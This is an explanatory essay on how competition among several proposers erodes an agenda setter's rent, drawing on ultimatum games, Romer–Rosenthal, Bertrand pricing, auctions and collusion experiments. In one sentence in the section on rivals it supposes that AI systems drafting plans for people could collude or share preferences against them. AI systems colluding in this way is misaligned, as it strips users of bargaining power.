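# Competition among several proposers as a check on the agenda setter's advantage

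## What is an agenda setter's rent, and why does a veto not remove it?

An agenda setter is a person or body that chooses which proposals come up for a decision. The agenda setter has power even when somebody else must approve each proposal. Economists and political scientists have studied the extent of this power since the 1970s. Such arrangements are common, and *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) gives several examples. The US Congress sends bills to a President who may veto them. Prosecutors choose the charges on which a judge or jury decides. An estate agent recommends a house, but the client has to make the offer.

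A *proposer* is a party that may put forward a draft or an offer. A *chooser* is a party that may accept one proposal or reject them all, but may not write its own. The *status quo* is whatever happens if the chooser rejects every proposal. It may differ from the present state of affairs. If an agency's budget lapses to zero after a rejection, the status quo is zero, however much the agency spent last year. The *surplus* is the parties' combined gain from agreement, compared with the status quo. A *take-it-or-leave-it offer* is a single proposal from a single proposer, with no second round.

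The *agenda-setter rent* is the part of the surplus that a proposer keeps because it controls the proposals. It is a rent in the economic sense because it comes from holding something scarce, the right to draft proposals, rather than from work or investment.

A chooser that can veto any proposal never has to accept a deal that leaves it worse off than the status quo, but the veto doesn't guarantee it anything better.

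### Dividing 100 units

Suppose a proposer and a chooser have 100 units of money to divide. The proposer names a division, and the chooser accepts or rejects it. If the chooser rejects it, both get nothing. Each cares only about their own money. Game theorists call this the ultimatum game. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, solves it by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first, then the one before it.

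The chooser moves last and compares only two amounts, the offer and zero, so it accepts any offer of one unit or more. The proposer foresees this, and anything it offers beyond the smallest acceptable amount reduces its own share. It therefore offers 1 of the 100 units and keeps 99, or offers 0 if it expects the chooser to accept when indifferent. If the money can be divided without limit, Osborne shows that zero is the only equilibrium offer, because the chooser would also accept half of any positive offer. The proposer's rent is the whole surplus, or all but one unit of it.

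The chooser could announce in advance that it will refuse anything below 50. If the proposer believed this, it would offer 50, and neither side could then do better by changing only its own plan. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium. The ultimatum game has many of them. As Schank and Miller (2026) explain in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, one exists wherever the lowest offer the chooser will accept equals the proposer's offer, and an even split is only one such point.

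The even split, however, rests on a threat that the chooser would not want to carry out. If the proposer ignores the announcement and offers 20, the chooser can accept 20 units or refuse and get nothing. Subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept, requires each party's plan to be the best available at every point the game could reach, even those it never does. A plan to refuse 20 fails that requirement, so only the lopsided division remains. Real people often reject low offers, but a chooser who cares only about money is still the right place to start, because this case shows how much control of the proposal is worth on its own.

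The proposer captures the whole surplus even when the status quo gives the chooser something. Suppose a rejection leaves the chooser with 30 units and the proposer with none. The surplus is then 70, because 30 of the 100 units are available without any agreement. The chooser refuses anything under 30, so the proposer offers 30 and keeps 70. The better status quo raises the chooser's payoff from zero to 30 and leaves the proposer less to capture, but the chooser still gets none of the surplus.

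### Choosing a policy on a line

In bargaining over money, one side's gain is the other's loss, but policy disputes usually have some common ground. Osborne's textbook models these disputes with a legislature under a "closed rule", in which a committee drafts a change in the law that the legislature may accept or reject but not amend.

Suppose each policy is a point on a line, such as a level of spending measured from some reference amount. The chooser's ideal is 0, the proposer's ideal is 5 and the status quo is −3. Each party wants the policy as close as possible to its own ideal and dislikes a miss equally in either direction.

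Backward reasoning works as before. The chooser, deciding last, accepts any policy that is no further from 0 than the status quo is, which means anything from −3 to 3. The proposer looks through that range for the point closest to 5 and offers 3. Policy therefore jumps from three steps below the chooser's ideal to three steps above it, and the chooser ends exactly as well off as it began. (A proposer worried that an indifferent chooser might say no could offer 2.99.)

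Both parties preferred 0 to the status quo of −3. With gains measured in distance, the proposer starts 8 steps from its ideal and finishes 2 steps away, a gain of 6, while the chooser gains nothing. If the chooser had been free to pick any policy, it would have picked 0, and both would have gained 3, with the proposer's distance falling from 8 to 5. So half of the proposer's gain comes from a shared interest in leaving the status quo, and it would have had that half without setting the agenda. The other 3 steps are the agenda-setter rent. The division of 100 units involved no shared gain, because a chooser free to name the division would have kept everything.

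With the two ideals fixed at 0 and 5, moving the status quo alone changes the outcome as follows.

| Status quo | Policies the chooser accepts | Outcome | Chooser's gain | Proposer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −8 to 8 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| −5 | −5 to 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| −3 | −3 to 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| −1 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 to 2 | 2 (no change) | 0 | 0 |

When the status quo is between −5 and 0, the outcome lands equally far from the chooser's ideal on the other side, so a worse status quo produces a worse outcome for the chooser. A status quo of −1 leads to 1, and −5 leads to 5. If the status quo is below −5, such as −8, the chooser does gain something, but only because the proposer has no reason to push past its own ideal of 5. When the status quo lies between the two ideals, as at 2, the parties want to move in opposite directions and the veto blocks any change. A veto therefore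 helps the chooser keep a tolerable status quo but does little to help it escape a bad one.

### Romer and Rosenthal's model

The line example is a small version of the model of local referendums in Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). A school superintendent or a public bureau proposes a budget, and the residents vote yes or no. The law fixes what happens if they vote no, which might be last year's budget or no budget at all. The setter wants the largest budget that can pass. Each voter has an ideal budget and likes a proposal less the further it is above or below that ideal. The setter knows these preferences and needs the votes of half the residents.

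If the status quo budget already equals or exceeds the ideal of the median voter (the one in the middle when voters line up by the budget they want), no increase can pass and the status quo remains. If the status quo is lower, the setter raises its proposal until the deciding voter is only just willing to accept it, which leaves that voter no better off than under the status quo. Other voters may gain, but close to half may lose. Romer and Rosenthal prove that as the status quo budget falls, the approved budget rises or stays the same. They also consider a setter with its own ideal budget, which behaves the same way but stops on reaching that ideal, as the proposer above stops at 5.

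One of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. On an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, if replacement is worthwhile, the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the condition of the old one. Under a lone setter, the old bridge's condition matters a great deal, because voters will pay more to replace a bridge in worse condition. In an example with three voters, if the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a new one even though all three would prefer a smaller one.

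A rule that lets the setter raise a certain amount of tax without approval can leave a large majority of voters better off than a rule that puts every tax to a vote. When every tax needs approval, the status quo is zero, so the setter can threaten voters with having no service at all. Romer and Rosenthal raise the same worry about zero-base budgeting, a reform then before Congress that would have required programmes to justify their whole budget afresh every few years. If most legislators would hate to lose a programme, a status quo of zero may give the agency more leverage than it had.

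They also saw a way to test the model. Oregon let each school district levy a sum without a vote, which grew by 6% a year from a base tied to the district's 1916 spending. Districts with a low base had to seek voters' approval every year with a very low status quo, in many cases zero. If school boards had the power of a lone setter, these districts should spend more than otherwise similar districts with a high base. The base should make no difference to spending if political competition delivered the median voter's ideal budget.

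These results are strong partly because they assume that the setter knows exactly what the other side will accept. Kartik and his co-authors drop that assumption, so their proposer does not know the chooser's ideal point and risks a veto by asking for too much. If the proposer thinks that ideals near the status quo are more likely than ideals near its own, its best plan is to offer a menu of every policy between the status quo and its own ideal and let the chooser pick. A chooser whose ideal lies in that range then gets exactly what it wants, even without a rival proposer. But a proposer who thinks that ideals near its own are more likely, and whose loss grows in proportion to a policy's distance from its ideal, should offer only its ideal policy.

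A lone setter may do even better than in the referendum model when a legislature decides by majority vote. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that a setter who can make a series of proposals, adapting each to the result of the last vote, gets its favourite policy or something very close to it, whatever the initial status quo and however far ahead the voters look. The result requires a fixed final round with enough rounds before it. The setter must also always be able to find a further change that both it and a majority prefer. This is almost always possible when policy has three or more dimensions, or when the setter can add transfers and no single voter holds a veto, but it is generally not possible when policy has only one dimension.

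### The question of rivals

Romer and Rosenthal attribute the setter's power to a barrier to entry. Voters who dislike a proposal cannot reject it and wait for a better one, because nobody else may propose one. The natural remedy is to let somebody else do so. Romer and Rosenthal end their article by asking whether some competition for the setter's position would move the outcome all the way to the median voter's ideal or leave part of the monopoly power intact.

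The same question applies wherever several parties may propose and a chooser picks among their drafts. Competition might give the surplus to the chooser, or the proposers might still keep much of it. The outcome could depend on how many proposers there are, what they want and the resources drafting takes. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence. If people come to rely on AI systems to draft their plans and agreements, drafts from several independently developed systems might let them keep bargaining power they would lose to a single system, unless the systems share preferences, collude, or differ so much in ability that the best one has no real competitor.

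## What changes when a second proposer can make an offer?

Suppose two proposers can each offer the chooser a division of the same 100 units. Neither sees the other's offer before making its own. The chooser sees both offers and accepts one or rejects both. The winning proposer keeps whatever it did not offer, and the loser gets nothing. If the offers are equal, the chooser picks one at random.

A and B are *selection-motivated proposers*, meaning each gains from having its own draft chosen. Here the gain is the money left over, but it could be a fee, a sale or an office.

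A lone proposer dividing 100 units could offer the chooser 1 and keep 99. If there are two proposers, A and B, and A offers 1, B can offer 2 and keep 98. A would then do better to offer 3, and each has a reason to keep outbidding the other until the offers reach 100. Suppose both offer 60. Each has an even chance of keeping 40, which is worth 20 on average, but either could offer 60.01 and keep 39.99 for certain. If the offers differ and the higher one is below 100, the loser would do better to top it. If the higher one is 100, the winner could offer less and still win. The only stable outcome is for both to offer 100, since neither can then gain by changing its offer. The chooser gets the whole surplus, so adding a third proposer would not increase the chooser's share.

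Economists know this argument from the theory of prices. In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand considered firms that sell the same product and compete on price. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, so the firms undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of making one more unit. In the division game, the "price" is the amount a proposer keeps, and a proposer cuts it by offering the chooser more.

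Kartik (2010), in *A Note on Undominated Bertrand Equilibria*, points out that this result is awkward because it requires both firms to charge exactly their cost in equilibrium. A firm that does so earns nothing whatever its rival does, while a slightly higher price could never earn less and might earn a profit.

The awkwardness disappears if offers come in fixed steps. Suppose A and B may offer only multiples of 5.

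| Both offer | Each expects to earn | One that raises its offer by 5 earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 95 |
| 50 | 25 | 45 |
| 85 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 0 |

Up to 85, raising the offer pays. At 90 it makes no difference, and at 95 it costs the proposer its remaining profit. Two proposers can therefore settle at 90, 95 or 100. With three proposers 90 is no longer stable, because each would expect only a third of 10 units and could have 5 by moving up to 95. The chooser gets nearly everything, and the winner keeps at most a step or two. (Experimenters have tried a game of this kind with nine proposers.)

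The same reasoning applies to policies on a line. In the earlier example, the chooser's ideal was 0, but a lone proposer moved policy from −3 to 3. Now suppose two drafting firms each earn a fee if the chooser adopts their draft, and neither cares about the policy itself. Any draft other than 0 loses to one that is closer to 0, so both firms propose 0. The chooser gets its ideal policy, as it would if it wrote the proposal itself.

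### When one proposer can offer more

Suppose A can create 100 units by working with the chooser and B can create only 70. B cannot offer more than 70 without losing money, so A can win by offering 70, or slightly more, and keep about 30. Under this *second-best rule*, the chooser gets about what the second-best proposer could offer, and the best proposer keeps the difference. In Bertrand's terms, the chooser values a product at 100, A can make it for nothing, and B can make it for 30, so A charges 30 and makes every sale.

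The chooser's share depends on how much the second-best proposer can create. If A could create 200 units instead of 100, the chooser would still get 70 and A's rent would rise from 30 to 130. If B could create 90 units instead of 70, the chooser would gain 20 at A's expense. A third proposer that could create only 50 units would not affect the split.

Textbooks are often vague about ties. If A and B both offer exactly 70, the chooser might pick B. A could offer 70.01 to be sure of winning, but 70.005 would also win and let A keep more, so A seems to have no best offer. Blume's *Bertrand without fudge* (2003) solves the problem by letting the weaker firm choose at random among offers just below its limit. For example, B could pick any offer between 60 and 70 with equal probability. If A offers 70, it wins and keeps 30. If A offers 69, it keeps 31 when it wins, but it wins only nine times in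 ten, for an average of 27.9. A therefore stays at 70, and B cannot do better because it cannot win at a profit.

Blume also notes equilibria in which the chooser gets more than 70. B might make offers close to 85, for instance, which would force A up to 85. But B would lose about 15 if the chooser ever took its offer, and it gains nothing by running that risk. Kartik proves that once such offers are ruled out, the second-best rule holds in every equilibrium.

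The losing offers may not look competitive. Myatt and Ronayne (2025), summarised by 190researchblog in *Revisiting Bertrand Competition with Captive Customers*, give each firm a few customers who will buy from nobody else, then let these groups shrink towards zero. The lowest-cost firm still serves the market at a price equal to the second-lowest cost, but all its rivals price above their own costs, and each sometimes charges the full monopoly price. So when a chooser receives one good offer and several poor ones, the proposers of the poor ones may still have put pressure on the winner.

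*The Size of the Cost Asymmetry and Bertrand Competition* (2009) describes a laboratory experiment that varied the gap between two firms' costs. In theory, the lower-cost firm charges its rival's cost whatever the gap, but average prices moved further from that prediction as the gap narrowed. A rival with closer costs may therefore sometimes leave the chooser with a higher price.

### The status quo matters less

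A lone proposer offers the chooser only what the chooser would get by rejecting everything. Once a rival can offer more, the rival's offer determines the chooser's payoff. In the table, A stays at 100 and B at 70, while the chooser's payoff under the status quo varies.

| Chooser's payoff if it rejects everything | Chooser gets from A alone | Chooser gets from A with B as rival | A keeps with B as rival |
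|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 |

With the rival present, the chooser gets 70 or its status quo payoff, whichever is larger. If its status quo payoff fell from 60 to 0, the chooser would lose 60 units when only A can propose, but nothing when B can also propose. Romer and Rosenthal's highway department could get a larger bridge approved when the old one was in worse condition. A rival department that gained from having its own plan adopted would remove that advantage.

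A second proposer, B, would also change the incentives of a dominant proposer, A. When A is the only proposer, it gains by making the status quo worse for the chooser, but once B can make a rival offer, A gains by making that offer worse instead. Each unit A takes off B's best offer goes to A, until that offer is no better for the chooser than the status quo.

### An extra bidder against a minimum price

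So far each proposer has known what the other could offer. Auction theory covers the case where proposers don't know this. The seller is the chooser, the bidders are the proposers, and each bidder knows only what the item is worth to it.

Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, compare two sellers. The first has N bidders and can commit to any selling procedure, including one with a minimum price. The second has N + 1 bidders but cannot make such commitments and must accept the highest bid. They prove that the second seller earns more on average.

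A minimum price is a threat to refuse low offers, which the chooser in the 100-unit game could not make credible. The theorem assumes that the first seller can make such threats credible, and an extra bidder is still worth more than that ability.

Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the item is worth nothing to the seller. A lone bidder accepts a price p with probability 1 − p, so the seller earns p(1 − p) on average. The best price is 1/2, which earns an average of 1/4. With two bidders and no minimum price, the seller can let the price rise until one drops out and receive the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3. More bidders raise this average further.

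| Bidders | Average revenue with no minimum | Average revenue with the best minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

In every row, adding a bidder raises the seller's revenue more than adding a minimum bid does, and with four bidders the minimum adds very little. Under the second-best rule, the winner still keeps the gap between its own value and the next highest. With two bidders that gap averages 1/3, as much as the seller gets. Bidders who look identical beforehand can still leave the winner a large rent, because one of them usually turns out to value the item more.

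Kirkegaard later found a short proof, which Hartline (2026) sets out in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*. The proof starts with the best possible procedure for N bidders and adds one more bidder, who takes no part except to receive the item free whenever it would have gone unsold. Revenue is unchanged, but the item now always sells. An ordinary auction earns the most among all procedures that always sell, so an ordinary auction with N + 1 bidders must earn at least as much as the best procedure with N.

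Hartline also notes that, by the theorem, an auction with no minimum price earns at least half of what the best procedure would earn when there are two bidders, and at least 1 − 1/n of it when there are n. The seller can run this auction without knowing how the bidders' values are distributed, but would need to know that to set the best minimum.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The bidders are symmetric. Their values may differ, but nobody could tell beforehand which bidder is likely to have the higher one.
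- Every bidder is serious, meaning that it values the item at least as much as the seller does.
- Marginal revenue slopes downward. To sell a little more often, a seller must lower its price, and the extra revenue from doing so has to shrink as sales become more likely.

To show that the auction beats any negotiation with one fewer bidder, Bulow and Klemperer also assume that bidders are risk-neutral and have independent private information.

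The extra bidder can be worth less than the minimum price when these assumptions fail. In the example with values from 0 to 1, suppose the second bidder is serious only with probability p. Average revenue without a minimum falls to p/3, which is at least 1/4 only if p is at least 3/4. Bidders can also be unequal, as in timber auctions, where mills usually outbid loggers. *Semiparametric Quantile Models for Ascending Auctions with Asymmetric Bidders* (2019) estimates that in small auctions the best minimum price would earn more than an additional logger. An additional mill would earn less than the minimum price only when there were two bidders to begin with, and the difference would be much smaller.

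Bulow and Klemperer apply their result to company takeovers. In 1993 the film company Paramount agreed to sell itself to Viacom, knowing that QVC was also interested. The deal gave Viacom options on 24 million Paramount shares and a $100 million fee if anybody else bought the company. The two boards argued that Paramount had obtained a higher price by shutting others out. The Delaware courts sided with QVC, and Bulow and Klemperer agree, because a seller that expects another serious bidder should generally go straight to an auction.

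### Who has the last word

In later work, Bulow and Klemperer say auctions appeal to sellers because bidders compete simultaneously. If proposers move in turn instead, the chooser can lose the benefit of competition. Suppose A and B can each create 100 units, but A offers first, B sees the offer, and the chooser picks B if the offers are equal. B will match any offer below 100, so A cannot win at a profit and earns nothing whether it offers 99, offers 1 or stays out. If A offers 1, B matches it and keeps 99, and the chooser gets no more than it would from a single proposer.

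A has no strong reason to choose any particular offer, so small considerations can decide what it does. If writing an offer takes A any money or effort, it doesn't make one. Or suppose A and B face many choosers, and a few of them pick an offer without comparing. A can win only those few, so it offers as little as possible, and B needs to offer only slightly more to win everyone else. Adding more proposers who move before B would not help.

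Which proposer goes last also matters. If B can create only 70, A can offer slightly more than 70 and B will not match it, so the second-best rule still holds. If instead A can create only 70 and B can create 100, A can never win, and B again faces no pressure.

Contracts often let one party respond last through a right of first refusal, which in its simplest form lets the holder match the best offer anyone else has made. For example, suppose two bidders, A and B, have values between 0 and 1. If both submit sealed bids and the winner pays its own bid, each bids half its value. If B may instead match A's bid, A still bids half its value, but A's bid alone sets the price.

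| Average gain | Both bids sealed | B may match A's bid |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| A | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| B | 0.167 | 0.292 |
| Total | 0.667 | 0.625 |

The seller again gets 1/4, the same amount it could have got from one bidder by setting a well-chosen fixed price. The total falls because B sometimes gets the item when A values it more.

Burguet and Perry (2008), in *Preferred Suppliers in Auction Markets*, study the same arrangement with a buyer and any number of suppliers. The favoured supplier gains and each of its rivals loses. A buyer might still agree to the arrangement because, under fairly standard conditions on costs, the buyer and the favoured supplier gain jointly at the rivals' expense. The supplier can therefore pay for the right in advance and leave both of them better off. In the table above, B's gain of 0.125 would likewise cover the seller's loss of 0.083.

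The joint gain depends on the type of auction. In *On the Right-of-First-Refusal*, Bikhchandani, Lippman and Ryan find that when each bidder's value is private, the holder's benefit equals the seller's cost. Burguet and Perry attribute the difference to that model's second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and so can't adjust the price it pays.

Grosskopf and Roth (2009) explain in *If you are offered the Right of First Refusal, should you accept?* that in an open auction with rising bids, the holder of a right of first refusal can stay out of the bidding and match the final price. If three bidders value an item at 100, 70 and 40, and the first holds the right, bidding between the other two stops at 40 and the holder takes the item at that price. The seller gets 40, the third-highest value, instead of 70, the second-highest.

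Grosskopf and Roth also examine a version of the right that can hurt its holder. The US network NBC had such a right over the show *Frasier*. The studio first had to make NBC a final offer. If NBC refused, the studio could sell to another network at that price or higher, but NBC could match anything lower. The studio could therefore name a high price and truthfully tell the next network that if it bid less, NBC would match the bid and keep the show. This strengthened the studio's position against both networks. In laboratory bargaining games, the right changed outcomes in the direction the theory predicted, but the divisions differed from those predicted.

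Isenhardt, Seifert and Hüttel (2023), in *Tenant Favoritism and Right of First Refusals in Farmland Auctions*, compared two public agencies that sold farmland in Saxony-Anhalt, in eastern Germany, between 2007 and 2018. One let sitting tenants match the highest sealed bid and the other did not. Among similar plots, the study found fewer bidders and lower prices where tenants had this right. Some of the difference may be because the agency that gave tenants the right also advertised its sales less widely and told tenants about them early.

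This problem arises when the chooser gives only one proposer the final reply. A chooser can avoid it without keeping offers secret. In an open auction, every bidder sees the current price, and the second-best rule still holds because everyone can reply. Sealed offers prevent the problem only if the chooser does not afterwards ask a favoured proposer to match the best one.

### What the result assumes

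The chooser gets nearly everything from equal rivals, or the second-best amount from unequal ones, under these conditions:

- The proposers and the chooser care only about their own gains. People may also care about fairness, or reject an offer that insults them.
- Each proposer gains only if the chooser picks its own draft. A proposer that cares about the outcome may be content to lose to a similar draft.
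- Drafting costs nothing, and every draft reaches the chooser. Equal rivals expect to earn almost nothing from competing, so even a small cost could keep one of them out.
- The chooser can tell which draft is best for it. That is easy with units of money and much harder with a long contract.
- The proposers act independently and meet only once. If they expect to meet again, each may hold back today so that the other will hold back tomorrow.
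- At least two proposers can offer the chooser something much better than the status quo.

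## Do people in experiments compete the surplus away, and how many rivals does it take?

The argument that two equal rivals will bid away the whole surplus assumes that people want only money and don't make mistakes. But people often reject small offers in the ultimatum game, which casts doubt on the first assumption. Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991), in *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, compared two-person bargaining with a market in which many proposers competed for one chooser.

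### Nine bidders and one seller

In each market, usually nine buyers, the proposers, made offers to a single seller, the chooser. Offers could be up to 1,000 tokens, in steps of 5. The seller could accept or reject the highest offer. If the seller accepted, the winning buyer kept the rest of the 1,000 tokens and the other buyers got nothing. If the seller rejected it, everyone got nothing. The market ran for ten rounds, and the groups changed between rounds so that buyers could not reach an understanding with a fixed set of rivals.

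In theory the top offer should settle at 995 or 1,000, and it quickly did. Between the third and seventh rounds, both markets in a session were at that level, and no seller ever rejected a top offer. The 1,000 tokens were worth about $10, so a buyer who won at 995 earned about five cents. Markets also converged in the sessions Roth and colleagues ran with $30 at stake.

Only two of the nine buyers have to bid this high. Once two offer 1,000, the other seven earn nothing whatever they offer. A chooser with nine proposers therefore gets everything as long as any two of them offer all of it.

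In the bargaining sessions, which had one proposer and one chooser, Roth and colleagues instead found agreements far from the theoretical prediction, frequent disagreements and differences between countries. In the final round, about 70% of proposers offered between 40% and 50% of the money, and only 3% offered less than 20%.

### Why a taste for fairness does not stop the bidding

It might seem odd that people who reject an unfair split in one game would bid their way to a far more unequal one in another. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, show that the same preferences can produce both results. In their model, some people dislike inequality, especially when they are the ones behind. With n people, person i gets the following utility from a division in which each person j receives x_j:

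U_i = x_i − α_i × (sum of the amounts by which others are ahead of i) / (n − 1) − β_i × (sum of the amounts by which others are behind i) / (n − 1)

Here α measures how much a person minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1, and no larger than α. Both are zero for a purely selfish person.

Suppose Ana has α = 1 and β = 0.5. If Ana is the chooser and a lone proposer offers 20 out of 100, accepting is worth 20 − 60 = −40, because the proposer would be 60 units ahead. Refusing is worth 0, because both would get nothing, so Ana refuses. Ana would turn down any offer below one third of the money.

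Now suppose Ana is one of two proposers and the rival offers 60. If Ana offers less and loses, the chooser gets 60, the rival gets 40 and Ana gets nothing. That outcome is worth −(60 + 40)/2 = −50 to Ana. If Ana offers 61 and wins, Ana gets 39, the chooser is 22 ahead and the rival is 39 behind. That is worth 39 − 11 − 9.75 = 18.25. Even if the rival offers 98, Ana does better by winning with 99, worth −48.25, than by losing, still worth −50.

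Ana can't make the outcome equal by holding back, because the rival will still trade with the chooser. By outbidding the rival, Ana at least gets some money and ends up ahead of the rival. Fehr and Schmidt prove that, whatever the values of α and β, the only subgame perfect outcome is that at least two proposers offer everything and the chooser accepts. The proposers don't need to know one another's preferences. The market results therefore don't show that the buyers were selfish, since people who care a great deal about fairness should behave the same way.

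The result changes if the winning proposer can destroy the deal afterwards. Fehr and Schmidt describe a variant in which the chooser accepts an offer and the chosen proposer then decides whether to go ahead or withdraw, leaving everyone with nothing. Ana would withdraw any offer above about 71, because she would rather everyone got nothing than end up so far behind the chooser. A chooser who suspects this may prefer an even split to a higher offer that might fall through, so the proposers have less reason to outbid one another. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that fairness matters more in labour markets than in most goods markets for a similar reason, since a worker who feels underpaid can work less hard. The same could apply to any proposal that depends on the proposer's later cooperation.

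### One rival instead of eight

*Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition* (Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr, 2008) tested much weaker competition than nine proposers, by giving a lone proposer just one rival. Students in Zurich divided 100 units over 20 rounds, with new partners drawn at random each time. In one version, a single proposer made an offer to a chooser. In another, two proposers made simultaneous offers, and the chooser could accept either or reject both.

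Offers could be any whole number, so two selfish and error-free proposers should both offer 98, 99 or 100. The average accepted offer was 70.3 over all 20 rounds and 77.8 in the last round. With a lone proposer, the averages were 42.7 and 41.1. Adding a second proposer nearly doubled the chooser's share in the last round, but the winner still kept about 22 units. With two proposers, accepted offers rose mostly in the first ten rounds and showed no significant trend over the last nine, so a little more practice would probably not have raised them to the predicted level.

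In theory, adding a second proposer raises the chooser's share from almost nothing to almost everything. In the laboratory, the chooser already gets around 41 with one proposer, because proposers fear rejection and some want to be fair. Competition still helps the chooser a lot, but it has less to add than in theory.

Fischbacher and colleagues explain the remaining gap by allowing for mistakes. They use a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(u/μ), where u is its expected payoff and μ measures how prone people are to error. People also take each other's errors into account.

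These errors weaken the incentive to outbid. If a rival always offers 80, the best reply is 81. But suppose the rival is equally likely to offer any amount between 60 and 100. The best offer is then 80, which wins half the time and leaves the proposer 20 units, for an average gain of 10. An offer of 98 wins 95% of the time but leaves only 2 units, for an average gain of 1.9. If both proposers think this way, neither has much reason to offer close to 100.

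More rivals reduce this problem. Suppose again that each rival's offer is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100. A proposer's best offer is then 80 against one rival, 90 against three and about 96 against eight. Two proposers are enough if nobody makes mistakes, but when people do, each extra proposer pushes offers closer to the limit.

The Zurich data fit this account. Offers of 65 and 70 earned proposers the most on average, and 61% of offers in the last ten rounds were between 60 and 80. The fairness model alone predicted offers close to 100 with two proposers. The error model with selfish players could produce average offers of 40 from a lone proposer only if many proposers offered more than half, and almost nobody did. A model combining fairness and errors came close to the actual averages in both games.

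Fischbacher and colleagues also tested competition among choosers, with one proposer and several choosers who could each accept the same offer. If more than one accepted, the computer picked one at random. In the last round, the average accepted offer was 41.1 with one chooser, 18.8 with two and 13.8 with five. A lone chooser can punish a low offer by refusing it, but when there are several choosers, another may accept the offer instead. Choosers who expected this were less willing to refuse.

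### Two, three and four rivals

The Zurich participants met new partners each round, whereas Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, kept the same rivals together. Each participant ran a firm that set a price between 0 and 100, and 300 simulated customers all bought from the cheapest. The firms had no costs, so the lowest price was the part of each customer's surplus that the proposers kept. Groups of two, four, six or eight played 29 rounds without communicating or knowing in advance which round would be the last.

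From the sixth round to the last, the average selling price was 50.4 with two firms, 6.0 with four, 2.5 with six and 1.1 with eight. The table below converts these prices into the chooser's share and compares them with results from the other experiments.

| Experiment | Proposers | Same rivals every round? | Chooser's share out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues, last round | 1 | No | 41 |
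| Fischbacher and colleagues, last round | 2 | No | 78 |
| Fonseca and Normann, round 6 onwards | 2 | Yes | 50 |
| Fonseca and Normann, round 6 onwards | 4 | Yes | 94 |
| Fonseca and Normann, round 6 onwards | 6 | Yes | 97.5 |
| Fonseca and Normann, round 6 onwards | 8 | Yes | 99 |
| Roth and colleagues, after convergence | Usually 9 | No | 99.5 to 100 |

Two proposers left the chooser with 78 units when partners changed and 50 when they stayed the same. Repeated contact probably explains part of the difference, but the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, Fonseca and Normann's customers were automated and always took the best price, while Fischbacher and colleagues' choosers were people.

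After the first five rounds, the lowest price in the two-firm groups was never 0 or 1, the levels that theory predicts for firms that meet only once, but with eight firms it was 0 or 1 in 94% of cases. However, the average posted price rose from about 18 with four firms to 29 with eight. Fonseca and Normann attribute this rise mainly to firms that posted high prices as a signal to the others, which happened more often in large groups. The signals did little for these firms because customers paid only the lowest price.

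Dufwenberg and Gneezy studied the same price-setting game in 2000 with rivals who changed at random. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists their work among five studies that found less competition and higher profits with two price setters than with more. So two price setters compete less than four do, even when their rivals keep changing.

*Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) covers groups of three, which Fonseca and Normann did not test. It combines earlier results with two new experiments on 368 people. Tacit collusion, in which rivals hold back from competing without an explicit agreement, fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four. Earlier work could not establish the difference between three and four.

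Many of these experiments use Cournot markets, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. These markets are a looser match for rival proposals, because the firms make some profit even without colluding. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, compared markets with two, three, four and five firms. They found some collusion with two firms, while three tended to produce what theory predicts without collusion. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some produced so much that prices were close to those of a perfectly competitive market.

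People might learn to collude if they had longer. Earlier experiments found that Cournot markets were very competitive for the first 25 to 50 rounds but slowly became more collusive over 1,200 rounds. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the test and found the same with two firms, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive.

Four is probably not the threshold in every market, however, and some might need more rivals or fewer. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude* argues that the number of firms matters through the incentive to collude, or through how obvious the collusive choice is. Adding a firm usually changes the incentive as well. If four firms share a high price equally, each gets a quarter of the profit, but a firm that slightly undercuts the others can take nearly all of it. With two firms, each already has half, so it has less to gain by undercutting.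 An experiment that changes only the number of firms can't separate these effects.

### When the proposers can talk

Fonseca and Normann then let the same groups exchange typed messages for a minute before each round. Their promises weren't binding, but prices rose in all 24 groups.

| Firms | Chooser's share without messages | Chooser's share with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 94 | 19 |
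| 6 | 97.5 | 35 |
| 8 | 99 | 45 |

The chooser got slightly less from eight proposers who could talk to each other than from two who could not. Letting proposers talk hurt the chooser most in groups of four, which had been competing hard but could still coordinate fairly well once they could talk. Pairs had less to gain from talking because they already kept half of the surplus without it.

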